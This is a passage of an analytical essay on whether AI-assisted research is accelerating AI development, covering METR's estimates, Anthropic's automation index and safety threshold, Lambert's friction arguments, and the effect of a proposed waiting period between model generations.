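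One way to give the index's points a meaning is to relate them to training compute. If 15 points always correspond to a tenfold increase in compute, a steady 15 points a year is already exponential growth, and 30 points a year means that models improve as if compute were growing a hundredfold a year. On that scale, METR's result is a real acceleration. But compounding depends on how much each extra point speeds up research, as in the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues. If the last ten points made models much better at competition mathematics but only slightly better at choosing experiments, the index would rise faster for a while and then slow down.

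### Anthropic's automation index and its threshold

Anthropic also has an R&D Automation Index, which classifies pieces of AI research and development by how much of the work Claude does. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of this work under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The figure appears in a list of complaints about Anthropic's conduct that thezvi discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

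The rise is steep, but Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so a change in how those models rate work could look like a change in who does the work. The share of work Claude leads, like the share of code it writes, also doesn't measure the pace of progress.

Extrapolating the index is also risky. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly come near full automation by the end of that year. The share Claude leads rose from 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. A straight line through those points reaches 51 per cent in February 2027. If the odds (the share Claude leads divided by the share it doesn't) instead keep multiplying by the same factor, the share reaches 92 per cent that month. Two data points can't distinguish these curves, and the tasks left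 to people may be the hardest to hand over.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of automation, which Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) updated in August. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the threshold concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Anthropic first told investors, in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. On 10 November it amended the prospectus to say it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It added that it had not based the decision on what it had observed from current models.

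One day earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 with a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. In the card, the company wrote that it did not think the model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner argues that both statements can be true, because the card is about a single model and the prospectus is about where the company expects its research to go.

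thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, rejects the card's finding. METR's estimate refers to Model 4, while Mythos 5.2 is a variant of Model 3, but Mowshowitz considers the two reasonably close in ability. If METR thinks progress has sped up 1.9 times and perhaps 3 times, he argues, Anthropic can't confidently claim that a model only slightly weaker falls short. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, also thought after reading the assessment that the company had already crossed the threshold.

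Whether the threshold is met depends on what has to double. METR's central estimate for the total pace is about 2, which meets it. The part due to AI is about 1.6 in the calculation above, which falls short, though the range around it includes 2. The baseline also matters. AI was already giving researchers some help before October 2025, so a comparison with no AI at all would give a higher figure. The two findings are therefore compatible, but a threshold that a company can meet or miss by changing the comparison is a weak trigger for new precautions. McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast it is progressing and where it stands under the policy. To be useful, that analysis would have to state the baseline and separate AI's contribution from everything else.

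### The argument from friction

Lambert, writing in Interconnects before METR's assessment, expects AI progress to look more linear than exponential in retrospect. He calls the process "lossy self-improvement" because some of each gain is lost before it reaches the next model.

One objection is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can lower a single error score, and AlphaEvolve can speed up a single kernel, but a laboratory has to improve many abilities at once without damaging others. Lambert estimates that over 90 per cent of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance. He recalls that during his doctorate, researchers had high hopes for AutoML, a family of methods for automatically finding better network designs and settings, but it never changed his job.

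He also expects diminishing returns from using more agents at once. A researcher gains a great deal from three or four agents, and some can direct 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks every day. Lambert cites Amdahl's law, which describes how the part of a job that can't be divided limits the speed-up from extra workers. If 90 per cent of a project can be divided among agents, the speed-up from n agents is

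1 / (0.1 + 0.9/n)

Ten agents make the project 5.3 times as fast, 100 make it 9.2 times as fast, and no number of agents can make it more than ten times as fast. Copies of one model may speed it up less, because they tend to propose the same ideas.

The last source of friction is organisational. Someone has to decide which projects get the chips, and Lambert doubts that a company would let unsupervised agents control billions of dollars' worth of computing power. He considers this a smaller obstacle than the others, but thinks better models will never remove it.

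METR's findings count against part of this argument. The pace of progress on Anthropic's index doubled, so progress was not linear, and METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. METR is not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Amdahl's law also assumes that the undivided part of the work stays the same. If a better model can choose experiments as well as run them, that part shrinks, and a fall from 10 to 5 per cent would raise the limit on the speedup from ten times to twenty. But Lambert predicted that 2026 would feel like a huge step as laboratories picked the easiest gains, so one fast year fits his view too, and the disagreement is about what happens after those gains run out.

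In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, Ramez Naam (September 2026) looks for an acceleration in other measures and finds that OpenAI's results on real research tasks are flat. This helps balance an index of well-specified tasks, because research is the skill that has to improve if the loop is to compound. His finding is compatible with METR's, since the two concern different companies and different kinds of work. Models could be improving quickly at tasks with clear answers while barely improving at research. However, Naam wrote before METR published its results for Anthropic's unreleased models, and a flat score on hard tasks can hide progress if a model earns credit only when it gets every part right.

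Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) tested research ability more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, ended similarly. These results fit Lambert's argument, since execution was largely automated but judgement was still missing.

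Two case studies can't show how often agents fail, though, and both models are older than the ones METR's estimate is based on. The experiment also tested whether agents can work alone, whereas Anthropic's speed-up comes mainly from agents that help people. An agent whose finished paper would be rejected can still save its supervisor weeks of programming. Kirgis and colleagues' experiment is therefore good evidence against full automation in mid-2026 and much weaker evidence against acceleration. But if people must keep supplying the judgement, their limited time will eventually restrict the acceleration.

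### What a waiting period does to the loop

If each model speeds up the next, one way to slow the process is to delay when a new model starts to help. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in an essay on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before letting it help make later ones more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* adds that he wants Congress to require it of every frontier laboratory. Amodei wrote that AI can't yet build its successor without people but may be able to "in the near future".

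The effect grows as the loop gets faster. Suppose the first generation takes 100 days to produce the next, and each later generation takes 20 per cent less time than the one before. Without a wait, infinitely many generations would fit into 500 days. If all work on the next model stops during the wait, the cycles change as follows:

| Wait | First cycle | Tenth cycle | Time for ten cycles | Time for twenty cycles | Most cycles possible in a year |
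|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 days | 13 days | 446 days | 494 days | no limit |
| 14 days | 114 days | 27 days | 586 days | 774 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 160 days | 73 days | 1,046 days | 1,694 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 190 days | 103 days | 1,346 days | 2,294 days | 4 |

A 14-day wait lengthens the first cycle by 14 per cent but doubles the length of the tenth. The wait sets what Ord calls a minimum generation time, which rules out infinite growth, but growth can still be extremely fast. If each cycle doubled software efficiency, the 26 cycles that fit in a year would multiply it about 67 million times. A 60-day wait would limit the gain to about 64 times, and a 90-day wait to about 16 times.

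The table overstates the delay in the early cycles, because people and the previous model keep working during the wait. The laboratory loses only the new model's advantage over the old one. If the new model makes research 20 per cent faster, the old one does in 14 days what the new one would have done in 11.7, so a 14-day wait sets research back about 2.3 days. A 90-day wait sets it back 15 days. The rule therefore delays research only a little while each model is slightly more useful than the last, but much more if one model brings a sudden jump in research ability, which is also when extra time for testing would be most valuable.

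Judging by Anthropic's schedule, even a 14-day wait could matter. The training runs for Models 2, 3 and 4 seem to have finished roughly four to six weeks apart, so the wait would take up between a third and a half of each gap, and a 60-day wait would be longer than the whole gap. But some of these runs may have overlapped, and a lab could respond to the rule by training fewer models with a larger improvement in each, which would reduce the number of cycles without slowing progress much.

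Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. A single postponement delays every later model by the same amount without changing the pace of the loop, whereas a waiting period slows the loop because it applies to each generation.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the company keeps to the 14 days. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt, and Anthropic decides which projects count. The limits of the exemption are hard to enforce because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it a better research assistant. Independent evaluators with access to usage records could at least check whether capability teams were running the new model. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices, which might provide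 that access.

A waiting period also depends on the model's parameters being frozen. It starts when a training run ends with a new checkpoint, and during the wait the laboratory can test a model that isn't changing. If a model learned continuously while it helped with research, it would have no release date from which to count 14 days. A regulator would have to limit the rate of learning, which nobody can yet measure reliably.
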